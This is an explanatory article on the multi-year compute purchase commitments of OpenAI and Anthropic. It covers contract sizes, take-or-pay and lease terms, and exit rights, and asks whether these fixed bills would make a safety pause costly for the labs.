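# Long-term compute purchase commitments and their effect on the conduct of frontier AI labs

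## Why AI labs buy computing power years ahead

A compute commitment is a contract or lease in which an AI company agrees to pay for computing power it will receive later, often over five to ten years. The main buyers are frontier labs, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The best-known of these contracts were signed by OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. By November 2026, Anthropic had agreed to pay about $900.9 billion, most of it for computing, with some payments due as late as 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Anthropic must pay much of this whether or not it uses the capacity.

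The commitments matter for AI safety because a lab may find that a model is dangerous and want to halt its training, hold back its release or withdraw it from sale. Any of these can cost the lab revenue, while it must still pay for the computing power it agreed to buy.

Most of what outsiders know about the terms of these commitments comes from Anthropic's S-1, the prospectus a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic published it on 26 October 2026 and amended it in November, and its shares began trading on 19 November. OpenAI has filed only confidentially, so what is known about its contracts comes from press reports, its own announcements and the accounts of its suppliers.

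### What compute is for

Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models. The industry usually measures it by the electricity a site can draw. One gigawatt can supply a very large data centre or a cluster of them, and 4.5 gigawatts is about what four million US homes use.

Labs use compute for inference, capability research and safety research. Inference means running a trained model to answer requests, including those from paying customers. Capability research means training stronger models and running the experiments that lead to them. Safety research includes testing models for dangerous abilities and finding ways to make them behave as their developers intend. All three can run on the same machines. Anthropic describes its compute in the S-1 as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it decides the split.

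Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that $2.38 billion of this went to serving paying customers and at most another $640 million to free access to Claude. That leaves at least $5.93 billion, about two-thirds of the total, for training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models, which bring in no revenue at the time. This remainder includes safety research, but nobody outside the company can tell how much. Computing power is also fairly easy to move between uses. Anthropic has built software that assigns work to different makes of chip across different suppliers, and a lab that halts one kind of work can, at least in principle, use the machines for another.

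### Why labs rent, and why they order early

A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $50 billion, of which about $35 billion typically goes on chips, according to industry estimates in Mediafax's *Google și Anthropic, un acord privind serviciile cloud*. In June 2025 OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $10 billion. A company of that size cannot pay for several gigawatts of data centres out of its own income, so it rents computing power.

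Anthropic's accounts show that it spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and that by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. Global Data Center Hub (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* that the capacity is on other companies' balance sheets, and that those companies can finance it because the lab has promised to pay. Lenders want a building's tenant to be unable to leave easily, which is probably much of the reason the promises are so long and so firm.

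Anthropic rents computing power from its three main cloud suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also invest in it, buy its products and sell rival AI models. Anthropic warns investors that these suppliers could put their own compute needs first (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). A lab that fears this has another reason to secure its share by contract. Anthropic has also started a programme called Anthropic Direct, in which partners secure the land, power and buildings for dedicated data centres, but it leases the machines there too.

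AI labs order computing power early because it takes a long time to supply. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026), new sites can need a grid connection, network upgrades and additional power generation. Permits and lawsuits can delay the connection, and chips and data-centre equipment can run short. Anthropic says in its prospectus that it bought capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and some of its contracts are for machines that suppliers will deliver between 2028 and 2031.

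Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at a conference in December 2025 that the company has to arrange computing capacity years before it knows what revenue the capacity will bring. It could lose customers to competitors if it orders too little, or be unable to pay if it orders too much. Amodei said that Anthropic therefore plans around a low-growth case near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, which it expects to beat about nine times in ten. Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments, excluding equipment leases, then rose from about $55 billion at the end of that month to about $265.6 billion six months later. Because Amodei spoke before this increase, his remark doesn't show whether Anthropic applied the same caution to the later contracts.

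Ordering too little compute also raises costs. When demand exceeds the capacity it has booked, Anthropic buys compute on short terms, usually at a higher cost per unit. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found $5.0 billion of this more expensive compute for a single quarter in the amended S-1.

Orders made a year or more earlier largely fix what a lab spends on compute, so its revenue can grow faster or slower than that spending. Anthropic earned 40 cents of revenue for each dollar it spent on compute in the first quarter of 2025, and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. The company links the rise to buying early, because demand surged while the capacity it was paying for did not vary with demand. The ratio falls if new capacity arrives without new customers, and Anthropic warns investors that its margins may shrink for this reason.

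### From Azure to the contracts of 2026

OpenAI at first relied on one large supplier of computing power, Microsoft, which provided it through its Azure cloud service. Microsoft was also OpenAI's main financial backer and had invested $13 billion in it. In 2025, while its relations with Microsoft were growing tense, OpenAI began buying computing power from other suppliers on a very large scale.

The push to secure computing power years ahead became public in January 2025, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Larry Ellison, the founder of the software and cloud company Oracle, joined President Trump at the White House to announce a data-centre project called Stargate. The Japanese investor SoftBank was also a partner. The partners planned to spend at least $100 billion at first and $500 billion in the following years, but nobody had yet published a contract that bound OpenAI to pay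 such sums. OpenAI later used the name Stargate for all its data-centre projects, so the $500 billion figure is hard to match to any one obligation.

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Oracle strike $300B cloud computing deal to power AI* (2025) traces how the binding part of OpenAI's commitment became public. In June 2025 Oracle disclosed a cloud agreement worth more than $30 billion a year without naming the customer. In July OpenAI said it had agreed to buy 4.5 gigawatts of capacity from Oracle, but gave no price. The price, $300 billion over roughly five years, became public in September. That is about $60 billion a year, or six times OpenAI's annual revenue at the time.

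Further announcements that month brought OpenAI's planned capacity to 20 gigawatts worldwide, at a cost the *Wall Street Journal* estimated at $1 trillion. Some analysts worried that demand might not keep pace. Altman acknowledged the risk to the industry: "Someone is going to lose a phenomenal amount of money," he said, as quoted in *OpenAI On the Road to Trillion-Dollar Spending*, though he expected the winners to gain even more. On 20 November 2026, Oracle said the first Stargate site, in Abilene, Texas, was nearly complete and its contract with OpenAI was fully funded, according to CNA's *Oracle says OpenAI infrastructure deal is fully funded after final capital raise*. OpenAI trained its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, at Abilene. Building is slow, even at this first site, which was still unfinished almost two years after the White House announcement.

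Anthropic started signing large contracts later, but then signed several quickly. In October 2025 it agreed to take more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips, called TPUs, during 2026. InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* lists two deals from April 2026, a ten-year one with Amazon for more than $100 billion and one with Google and the chip designer Broadcom for about 3.5 gigawatts from 2027. In May the rocket company SpaceX, which by then owned large AI data centres, disclosed that Anthropic was renting capacity from it for $1.25 billion a month. Anthropic signed further deals with SpaceX up to October, and it also has contracts with Microsoft and several smaller suppliers.

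Anthropic's explanation to investors is that computing power is becoming the key constraint on AI development. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* quotes a confidential draft of the prospectus, in which the company expects future demand for advanced AI to be "limited principally by the availability of compute". If that is right, the lab that books capacity first can serve customers whom other labs have to turn away. Anthropic has a commercial interest in investors believing this, but it also told them that demand had consistently exceeded the compute it had, which gives the claim some support.

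### Take-or-pay, backlog and run rate

Many of these contracts are take-or-pay, meaning the buyer pays for a minimum quantity even if it uses less. Suppose a small lab promises a cloud company at least $100 million a year for five years. In the first year it uses and pays for $120 million of compute. In the second year customers leave and it uses only $60 million, but it still pays $100 million, including $40 million for compute it didn't use. In the third year it finds a serious fault in its model and switches everything off, but it still pays $100 million.

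Anthropic's agreement with Google commits the company to a minimum level of spending. "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference," Anthropic wrote in its draft prospectus, adding that similar terms apply to Amazon. Other contracts are less binding. From 2027, Anthropic can end its SpaceX agreements on 90 days' notice, so a large announced total may include a good deal of money that the lab could choose not to spend.

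The same promise is an asset to the supplier, which counts it as backlog, meaning contracted revenue it has not yet earned. Company accounts report backlog as "remaining performance obligations". Oracle added $317 billion of it in the quarter when it signed OpenAI and two other customers, and its share price rose by more than 42% in a day. The value of backlog depends on the customer's ability to pay, but it can be hard to tell from a supplier's filings who the customer is. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, notes that Google's and Amazon's filings include their deals with Anthropic only as part of a larger total.

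At the end of June 2026, Anthropic's customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion of future services, while Anthropic had contracted to buy hundreds of billions of dollars of computing power. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that roughly 80% of its revenue in the first half of the year came from business customers who pay by usage, and that many customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. The company has been trying to move large customers onto multi-year contracts that offer lower prices in exchange for minimum payments.

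Run rate is the revenue of a recent month or quarter scaled up to a year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), which gives a run rate of about $68 billion. The revenue it booked in the twelve months to the end of September was about $35 billion. Both figures are correct, but a reader who compares a compute bill with the wrong one will misjudge the burden by a factor of about two. For a company growing this fast, run rate is the better guide to the present, but it assumes that customers will keep spending at the latest pace, which is in doubt.

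### Do the bills drive the labs, or the labs the bills?

One view is that fixed computing bills force labs to grow and make it unaffordable for them to stop. Anthropic comes close to saying that its bills force growth. "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly," it tells investors, to generate the cash its commitments require. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) estimates that annual revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars for the company to recoup the spending. On this view, a lab under such pressure will release models sooner and test them less. When it meets a danger that calls for a halt, its leaders will look for reasons to continue, because halting would end the income but not the payments.

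A rival view is that the purchase commitments result from what the leading labs already intended to do. The labs chose to sign because they wanted to train stronger models and sell them widely, which requires computing power. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi interprets the prospectus as a business plan built on using AI to improve AI, and as a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. A company that believes this would hurry even if it owed nothing. Anthropic also isn't short of money for now. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, against $70.7 billion of commitments due in the following twelve months, and it has since raised more by selling shares.

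If the bills drive the labs' conduct, easier exit terms or larger reserves would make a safety pause more likely. If the bills only reflect the labs' intentions, those reforms would change little, and anyone who wants a pause would have to change what the leaders believe or what the law requires. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing how much the labs have really promised, how much of it they could escape, and how a bill could affect a decision about safety. It also requires checking whether evidence from other industries, or from what the labs did in 2026, shows that this has happened.

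## How much the labs have promised to pay

OpenAI's five main cloud contracts total between $720 billion and $730 billion, based on announced or reported amounts. Anthropic puts its purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion. The totals cited for both companies vary widely because some combine plans with contracts, some add maximum payments to minimum ones, and the periods covered range from five years to almost twenty.

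### The main contracts

Anthropic's entries in the table are based on its prospectus. Tom's Hardware lists the terms from the October version, and Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) gives the main sums as Anthropic amended them on 2 November. OpenAI's entries are based on company announcements and press reports from 2025 and 2026. The table doesn't reflect any changes that OpenAI and its suppliers may have since made to their contracts privately.

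| Buyer | Supplier | Sum | Term | Start | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Oracle | About $300 billion | About five years | 2027 | First site, in Abilene, nearly complete in November 2026 |
| OpenAI | Microsoft (Azure) | $250 billion on top of earlier purchases | Not published | Signed October 2025 | As announced |
| OpenAI | Amazon (AWS) | $38 billion, plus $100 billion | Seven years; eight for the extension | November 2025 | Extended in February 2026 |
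| OpenAI | CoreWeave | Up to $22.4 billion | Five years for the first contract | Signed March 2025 | Enlarged twice during 2025, from $11.9 billion |
| OpenAI | Cerebras | More than $10 billion | Through 2028 | 2026 | Press reports in April 2026 put it above $20 billion |
| Anthropic | Google | At least $121.3 billion | To July 2033 | April 2026 | Minimum raised in November 2026 |
| Anthropic | Amazon (AWS) | At least $110 billion | To April 2036 | May 2026 | Unchanged since the September draft |
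| Anthropic | Microsoft (Azure) | At least $44.9 billion | To May 2033 | November 2026 | Up from $30 billion a year earlier |
| Anthropic | SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | May 2026 | Full capacity expected in December 2026; Anthropic can leave from 2027 |
| Anthropic | Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | Six years, into 2033 | End of 2027 | Signed August 2026 |
| Anthropic | Lambda | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | Reported around the end of August 2026 | Most of it depends on Lambda securing a building |
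| Anthropic | Broadcom (chip leases) | About $161.2 billion, before interest | Five years per lease | 2026, with more from 2027 | Some capacity already running |

The table lists the minimum Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and the maximum it could pay SpaceX and Nscale. Anthropic's seven contracts add up to about $644 billion, including $276 billion in minimums and $165 billion in maximums, so the company could end up paying more or less than the total.

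Contracts of similar total value can also differ greatly in annual cost. Anthropic's contracts with Google and SpaceX are each worth about $120 billion. The minimum payments to Google average about $17 billion a year over a little more than seven years. SpaceX will charge about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, once it has delivered all the capacity.

Both labs have enlarged contracts soon after signing them. This is one reason accurate reports published a few months apart can give different figures. Anthropic's first SpaceX contract was worth nearly $45 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). The maximum had risen to $84.5 billion by the September draft of the prospectus and to $120.5 billion by October. Anthropic announced a $30 billion Azure commitment in November 2025, according to AllMind's *Anthropic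 IPO Preview*, and that commitment has since grown by half.

Early reports sometimes cover only part of a deal. Augment's *Anthropic Signs $35B Cloud Deal With Lambda* gave a lower figure than the $41.3 billion in the prospectus. The difference is probably for a separate block of capacity, since Tom's Hardware found that $34.9 billion of the contract depends on one facility.

OpenAI would need about fifteen years to spend the $250 billion in its Azure contract at the rate it paid Microsoft in 2025. Its costs that year were $34 billion, and close to half of that went to Microsoft. Cape Fear Advisors cite these figures from OpenAI's accounts, which the journalist Ed Zitron reported and the *Financial Times* verified.

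In November 2025 Anthropic also announced a $50 billion project with Fluidstack, a British data-centre company, for sites in Texas and New York, as Liberal.gr's *Anthropic* reports. It has a 20-year deal worth $9.1 billion with Riot Platforms, according to Channel Insider's *Anthropic Inks $45B Cloud Computing Deal With Nscale Ahead of IPO*. Its supply agreement with the chipmaker AMD may be worth more than $20 billion but sets no fixed dollar amount.

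### OpenAI's plans are larger than its contracts

The largest figure for OpenAI came from Sam Altman, who wrote on X in November 2025 that the company was looking at commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. That total appears to have included plans as well as firm commitments. The contracts OpenAI had announced by then with Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon and CoreWeave add up to about $610 billion, less than half of that total. Much of the rest probably came from less definite agreements, such as a letter of intent with the chipmaker Nvidia for at least 10 gigawatts of equipment.

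In February 2026 OpenAI told investors that it aimed to spend around $600 billion on compute by 2030, which it presented as a more moderate target. In July it prepared a presentation for a computing deal that put the bill for 2026 to 2030 at about $856 billion. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, puts the increase at roughly 43%. She warns that the February target was for compute, while the July figure was for computing power and infrastructure, so part of the increase may come from a wider definition.

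Much of the apparent cut from $1.4 trillion to $600 billion came from counting fewer years. Spread evenly, $1.4 trillion over eight years is $175 billion a year, and $600 billion over the five years from 2026 to 2030 is $120 billion a year. OpenAI had lowered its planned annual spending by about a third, although the total fell by more than half. The July figure is $171 billion a year, which nearly restores the pace of November 2025. It may even exceed the earlier plan for the same years, because spending on compute is rising and the first five years of an eight-year plan would normally cost less than the average.

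Press reports have also given a figure of $750 billion. Like the others, it is of little use for comparison unless readers know which years and kinds of spending it covers.

The $600 billion and $856 billion figures are spending plans. They include payments that OpenAI's contracts require, but they may also include purchases that OpenAI has not yet signed for and could still drop. Some contract payments fall outside the plans, because Oracle's five years of services start in 2027 and will run past 2030. Subtracting the $720–730 billion of contracts from the $856 billion therefore does not show how much of the planned spending is optional.

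OpenAI may not pay for all of the construction itself. Between May and July it lowered the amount of cash it expected to burn by 2030 from about $305 billion to $278 billion, even though its planned compute bill was well above the February target. Stan attributes this to partners financing much of the construction. CNA reports that OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investment company MGX are expected to split the costs of the $500 billion Stargate plan. The Oracle contract pays for Stargate capacity, so adding its value to the $500 billion would count some of the same data centres twice.

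### Why Anthropic's totals differ

Anthropic's commitments grew very fast, so the date of a total matters. Its long-term commitments exceeded $417 billion by early 2026, compared with about $55 billion in non-cancellable commitments at the end of 2025, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026).

*Fortune* started from the same $417 billion and added an estimated $125–150 billion for more of Google's TPU chips, due between 2028 and 2031, for a total of $542–567 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. UA.News dates the $417 billion to the end of 2025, but Anthropic reported a much smaller sum for that date, so it probably signed most of those contracts in the following months.

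The $518 billion that Reuters reported in September came from a confidential draft of the prospectus and covered six partners. The amounts CNA lists reproduce it almost exactly:

- Broadcom: $161.2 billion
- Google: $111.1 billion
- Amazon: $110 billion
- SpaceX: up to $84.5 billion
- Microsoft: $31.4 billion
- AMD: about $20 billion

Reuters' total leaves out Nscale and Lambda, although Anthropic had reportedly reached deals with both by the end of August. In a passage that thezvi quotes, the *Wall Street Journal* included both in a total of around $450 billion, based on a draft prospectus. That total was still lower than Reuters', apparently because it covered only cloud agreements and left out the Broadcom leases.

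Anthropic left the total for its compute commitments blank in its October prospectus. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* put the seven contracts with Google, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceX, Broadcom, Nscale and Lambda at $637 billion. Adding about $20 billion for AMD and $125–150 billion for the later TPU capacity brings the total to $782–807 billion. MarketWatch reported $807 billion, and IBTimes UK cautioned that this figure combined firm commitments with potential spending.

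Anthropic gave its own figure of $895.4 billion on 2 November and raised it to $900.9 billion on 10 November. The final prospectus has the same figure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026). Anthropic's total excludes the $125–150 billion of later TPU capacity, so it is not simply the $807 billion plus late additions. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts the spending without fixed dollar commitments at $150–175 billion, which probably also includes AMD.

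The seven contracts in the table come to about $644 billion, so roughly $257 billion of Anthropic's total must come from other deals or from parts of these deals that outsiders have not priced. Some of these obligations must be very long, because Anthropic's payments continue until 2045 and the last contract in the table ends in 2036. Fluidstack and Riot may account for some of the gap, as may a five-year lease worth $125.2 billion that UA.News links to the Anthropic Direct programme. However, that lease may overlap with the Broadcom leases, so adding its full value could count some payments twice.

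Chip leases are particularly easy to count twice. In October, banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to put $63 billion into a new company that will buy Broadcom chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* describes the deal as a lease, while Muppidi and Huang, in *Future in motion*, count it as debt that Anthropic is raising. The new company will presumably use Anthropic's rent to repay its lenders, so adding the loan to the lease counts the same machines twice.

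About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's own $895.4 billion total was subject to termination rights or depended on conditions such as financing, sites and regulatory approval. Only about half of the total falls due by the end of 2030, so the total is a poor guide to what Anthropic must pay over the next few years. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) notes that the long period covered by the total makes it hard to compare with the earlier $518 billion, which covered a decade.

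The two labs' figures are not directly comparable either. OpenAI plans to spend $856 billion from 2026 to 2030, a total that includes future purchases. Anthropic's closest equivalent is the $447.5 billion it owes between October 2026 and the end of 2030, which excludes anything else it decides to buy for those years.

### How Google, Meta and xAI differ

Google and Meta also train frontier models, but they own much of their computing capacity and can pay for it out of their advertising businesses. Muppidi and Huang contrast companies like these, which have ample money and long credit histories, with Anthropic and OpenAI, which have to rent. Liberal.gr reports that by November 2025 Meta planned to build $600 billion of data centres over three years. The amount matches OpenAI's February target, but Meta's plan is for its own construction. Meta can scale back a site it has not started more easily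 than OpenAI can stop paying Oracle, though Meta can't recover what it has already spent.

xAI, the AI company Elon Musk founded, is now part of SpaceX and has its own data centres, called Colossus, whose spare capacity Anthropic rents. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* reports that SpaceX built its first two Colossus II clusters for $2.7 million per megawatt and could recover its investment in under a month. The construction figure almost certainly leaves out the chips, the largest cost of a data centre, so the real payback would take much longer. Even so, if xAI needed less computing power for its own models, SpaceX could try to rent out more of it.

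Companies that own their data centres also have fixed bills. The European Central Bank estimated that large technology companies had more than $4 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments in the second quarter of 2026, and warned that these can have economic effects similar to those of debt. Google and Meta differ from OpenAI and Anthropic mainly in having large, established businesses that would continue to bring in income if they withdrew an AI model.

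## How binding the contracts are

OpenAI and Anthropic have no comparable business to fall back on, so it matters a lot which of their commitments they could get out of. The table ranks the types of commitment from least to most binding.

| Kind of promise | Example | What the lab owes if it stops using the capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Letter of intent | OpenAI and Nvidia, at least 10 gigawatts | Nothing |
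| Option | Part of Anthropic's agreement with AMD | Probably nothing for capacity it hasn't taken up |
| Contract conditional on delivery | Anthropic and Nscale, up to $44.6 billion | Nothing for machines that never arrive, but the agreed price for those it has accepted |
| Cancellable contract | Anthropic and SpaceX, up to $120.5 billion | Payments until the notice period ends |
| Take-or-pay contract | Anthropic and Amazon, at least $110 billion | Whatever remains of the minimum |
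| Equipment lease | Anthropic and Broadcom, about $161.2 billion | All the remaining rent |

### Promises a lab can drop or leave

A letter of intent sets out the main points of a deal that two companies hope to sign, and normally neither owes the other anything if they never sign it. An option binds the seller but leaves the buyer free to decline. For example, Amazon has an option to invest another $20 billion in Anthropic, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*.

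Options on computing power are harder to find among the published deals. Anthropic's agreement with AMD works partly like an option, since its expected value assumes that Anthropic takes all the initial capacity, which suggests that it could take less. But Anthropic can't end the agreement unless AMD seriously breaches it, so some of that capacity is probably a firm order.

Other contracts bind the lab only if the supplier delivers. According to Tom's Hardware, Nscale bills Anthropic for machines once they are delivered and accepted, and Anthropic can leave if Nscale misses certain delivery or availability targets. Either side can drop $34.9 billion of the Lambda contract if Lambda fails to secure a building in time. *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, describes a similar term in Google's contract to rent computing power from SpaceX. If SpaceX missed a September delivery date,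 Google could leave, or take fewer chips for a lower fee.

These terms protect a buyer from paying for machines that don't exist. They wouldn't help a lab that wanted to stop for safety reasons, because each applies only if the supplier fails to deliver. Once Nscale's machines are running, Anthropic is bound to Nscale about as tightly as it is to Amazon.

The SpaceX agreements are the only large ones on Tom's Hardware's list that Anthropic can end at will. SpaceX wrote in its prospectus that either party could end the first agreements on 90 days' notice, and the passage Willison (2026) quotes includes no minimum period. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, then called the deal a "180-day lease with 90-day notice mutual cancellation thereafter", according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*. The initial periods in Anthropic's prospectus end later, in January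 and March 2027, probably because the two companies have since added capacity.

Suppose Anthropic decided at the start of December 2026, with all the SpaceX capacity running, to stop using it. If it can give notice only after the initial periods end, it would keep paying until some time between April and June 2027. At $3.1 billion a month, that comes to between $13 billion and $22 billion, depending on the exact dates and on how the capacity is divided between the agreements. Leaving at any time after March 2027 would cost about $9 billion. Both sums are large, but much smaller than the $120.5 billion maximum.

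Musk also said that SpaceX had asked for the short contract term because it might need the machines back. If so, Anthropic got its easiest exit because SpaceX wanted a way out for itself. SpaceX can also withdraw the capacity on 90 days' notice.

### Promises a lab must keep

Anthropic's largest cloud contracts are take-or-pay. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report on a draft of the prospectus, quoted by thezvi, Anthropic would spend $111 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $31 billion with Microsoft "regardless of actual usage". The minimums for Google and Microsoft have since risen. Anthropic can leave these contracts only if the supplier commits a material (serious) breach and doesn't fix it. It can also drop capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver.

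If Anthropic stopped using Amazon's cloud, it would still owe the rest of the $110 billion, but it is less clear when it would have to pay. If Amazon checks for a shortfall every year, Anthropic could soon face a charge after a six-month pause. If Amazon checks only when the contract ends in April 2036, Anthropic could use less for a while and catch up later without paying for anything it didn't use. The published minimum covers the whole term, which is consistent with either arrangement.

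CNA reported that about 80% of the $518 billion in the September draft was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. The contracts with Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom add up to $413.7 billion, almost exactly 80%, so the flexible remainder must be the SpaceX and AMD agreements. The proportion seems to have changed little since then. About 76% of the total Anthropic reported on 2 November had no conditions or termination rights. The SpaceX agreements and the conditional part of the Lambda contract probably make up most of the rest.

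Anthropic's equipment leases are even more binding. Neither Anthropic nor Broadcom can end them unless there is a default, so Anthropic owes five years of rent on each lease even if it switches the chips off.

Anthropic can postpone some of this rent. According to UA.News, a March 2026 deal allows it to cover certain quarterly payments by issuing Broadcom up to $42 billion of convertible notes, which are loans that can be repaid in shares. The notes normally carry 9% interest. If Anthropic misses revenue conditions in the agreement, the rate rises to 13% and the notes may convert into shares at 85% of the market price. A safety pause that cut Anthropic's revenue could therefore make it more expensive to postpone the rent when the company was most likely to need to.

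Broadcom has also promised to cover part of the loss if Anthropic stops paying rent on the equipment that banks and Blackstone agreed to finance in October. It would pay the difference between 72.5% of the outstanding amount and the equipment's sale price. If $10 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $5 billion, Broadcom would pay $2.25 billion. Its total liability could reach about $43 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* explains that such guarantees, which Google also gives, make the debt cheaper and attract more investors. They protect lenders, and Anthropic would presumably still owe the rent.

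Some suppliers also make their funding depend on the lab taking more capacity. Amazon has agreed to provide Anthropic with up to $15 billion in financing, in $5 billion installments as Anthropic reaches agreed levels of computing capacity. Google and AMD tie part of their funding to leases or to bringing their equipment into use. If Anthropic slowed its expansion, it could lose some of this money while still owing the minimum payments.

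### OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave

Most of these terms come from summaries in Anthropic's prospectus. One of OpenAI's actual contracts is partly public because CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, filed a redacted copy of their *Master Services Agreement* with the SEC. The agreement sets general rules, and separate order forms specify the number and type of machines OpenAI reserves. CoreWeave told investors that the vast majority of its revenue came from multi-year take-or-pay contracts.

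OpenAI is well protected against losing access. The agreement allows CoreWeave to suspend the service temporarily for four main reasons:

- a law-enforcement order, subpoena or injunction that expressly requires it
- a binding demand from a regulator that oversees CoreWeave or its affiliates
- an outage that both companies have planned
- a force majeure event, broadly one outside CoreWeave's control

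CoreWeave must notify OpenAI immediately, help it challenge a court order if OpenAI wishes, and restore the service as soon as it reasonably can. OpenAI pays nothing for services it doesn't receive during the suspension. The main exception is an official order that results solely from OpenAI's breach of the contract.

This relief applies when CoreWeave suspends the service, so it doesn't cover a lab that decides to leave the machines idle. OpenAI could perhaps ask CoreWeave to treat a safety pause as a planned outage, but CoreWeave would lose the fees and has no duty to agree. A regulator's order addressed only to OpenAI might not qualify either, because the wording refers to regulators that oversee CoreWeave.

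OpenAI can't rent out or resell the machines unless CoreWeave agrees, so it might not be able to sublet idle machines during a safety pause to recover some of their cost. CoreWeave redacted some of the wording around this restriction, so there may be exceptions that outsiders can't see.

Under the agreement, CoreWeave may substitute similar hardware only if this doesn't delay delivery or make the service perform worse, and it needs OpenAI's consent to change the technical specifications.

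CoreWeave has also used its OpenAI contract to borrow. A loan document published by Boardroom Alpha shows that CoreWeave assigned part of the contract to a co-borrower. Lenders who rely on OpenAI's payments would probably want a say in any reduction, which could slow even a friendly renegotiation.

### What nobody outside knows about the Oracle contract

OpenAI's largest contract, the $300 billion agreement with Oracle, is the one outsiders know least about. Neither company has published it, so outsiders don't know whether OpenAI owes a minimum each year, what it would pay to leave early, whether it can refuse capacity that arrives late, or whether it could sublet the data centres.

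Under US accounting rules, a supplier generally can't count as backlog the part of a contract that the customer could cancel without a substantial penalty. Oracle added $317 billion to its backlog after signing OpenAI and two other customers, which suggests that OpenAI can't cancel most of its contract cheaply. The backlog figure doesn't show what happens if Oracle delivers late, which is a real possibility given how long the Abilene site has taken. OpenAI would probably have to disclose more in a public prospectus, but Tom's Hardware reports that Sam Altman has ruled out a share sale in 2026.

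### How large promises have changed

Nvidia's letter of intent with OpenAI was the easiest to change. In September 2025 Nvidia said it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI installed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia equipment. In February 2026 Nvidia instead agreed to invest $30 billion as part of a wider funding round. Neither company had to pay to withdraw from the original plan, because the letter had never become a final contract.

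OpenAI and Oracle dropped a plan to expand the Abilene site beyond the capacity already under construction. According to press reports in March 2026, they did so because financing talks had dragged on and OpenAI's needs had changed. The companies could drop the expansion because they had not signed a contract for it and other technology companies wanted data-centre space. Their main $300 billion contract stayed in place. The dropped expansion is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI could get out of that contract.

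OpenAI and Microsoft rewrote an already binding agreement in April 2026. The new terms let OpenAI sell its products through any cloud company and cap the share of revenue it pays Microsoft. Microsoft no longer has to pay OpenAI a share of its own revenue, and it keeps its rights to use OpenAI's technology until 2032, though no longer exclusively. OpenAI had room to negotiate because it could offer something in return and because Microsoft, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, gains if it grows. Neither company announced a cut to the $250 billion of Azure services that OpenAI had agreed to buy.

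A buyer can also leave a contract if the supplier fails to deliver. Techzine's *Microsoft cancels some CoreWeave agreements over delivery problems* reports that Microsoft withdrew from some of its agreements with CoreWeave because of delivery problems and missed deadlines, citing a *Financial Times* report based on anonymous sources. If the report is accurate, Microsoft could leave because CoreWeave had not met its obligations. A lab that wanted to pause could not make that argument if its suppliers were delivering on time.

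The minimum payments in Anthropic's take-or-pay contracts have also changed, but they have increased. The minimum it must pay Google rose from $111.1 billion in the September draft to $114.5 billion in October and $121.3 billion in November, and the minimum for Microsoft rose by about $13.5 billion. Suppliers have good reason to agree to increases, but no published case shows a supplier giving up a take-or-pay minimum because a lab wanted less computing power.

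A lab might still persuade a supplier to release it from a contract if other customers wanted the same machines. Musk's wish to be able to reclaim SpaceX's capacity suggests that some suppliers would be glad to get theirs back. Getting released would be harder if few others could use the equipment. Amazon dedicated its Rainier data-centre campus to Anthropic's models. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA told *Fortune* that Google's TPUs are riskier to lease again than Nvidia's chips because fewer customers can use them. Anthropic's tightest contract, the Broadcom lease, is for TPUs.

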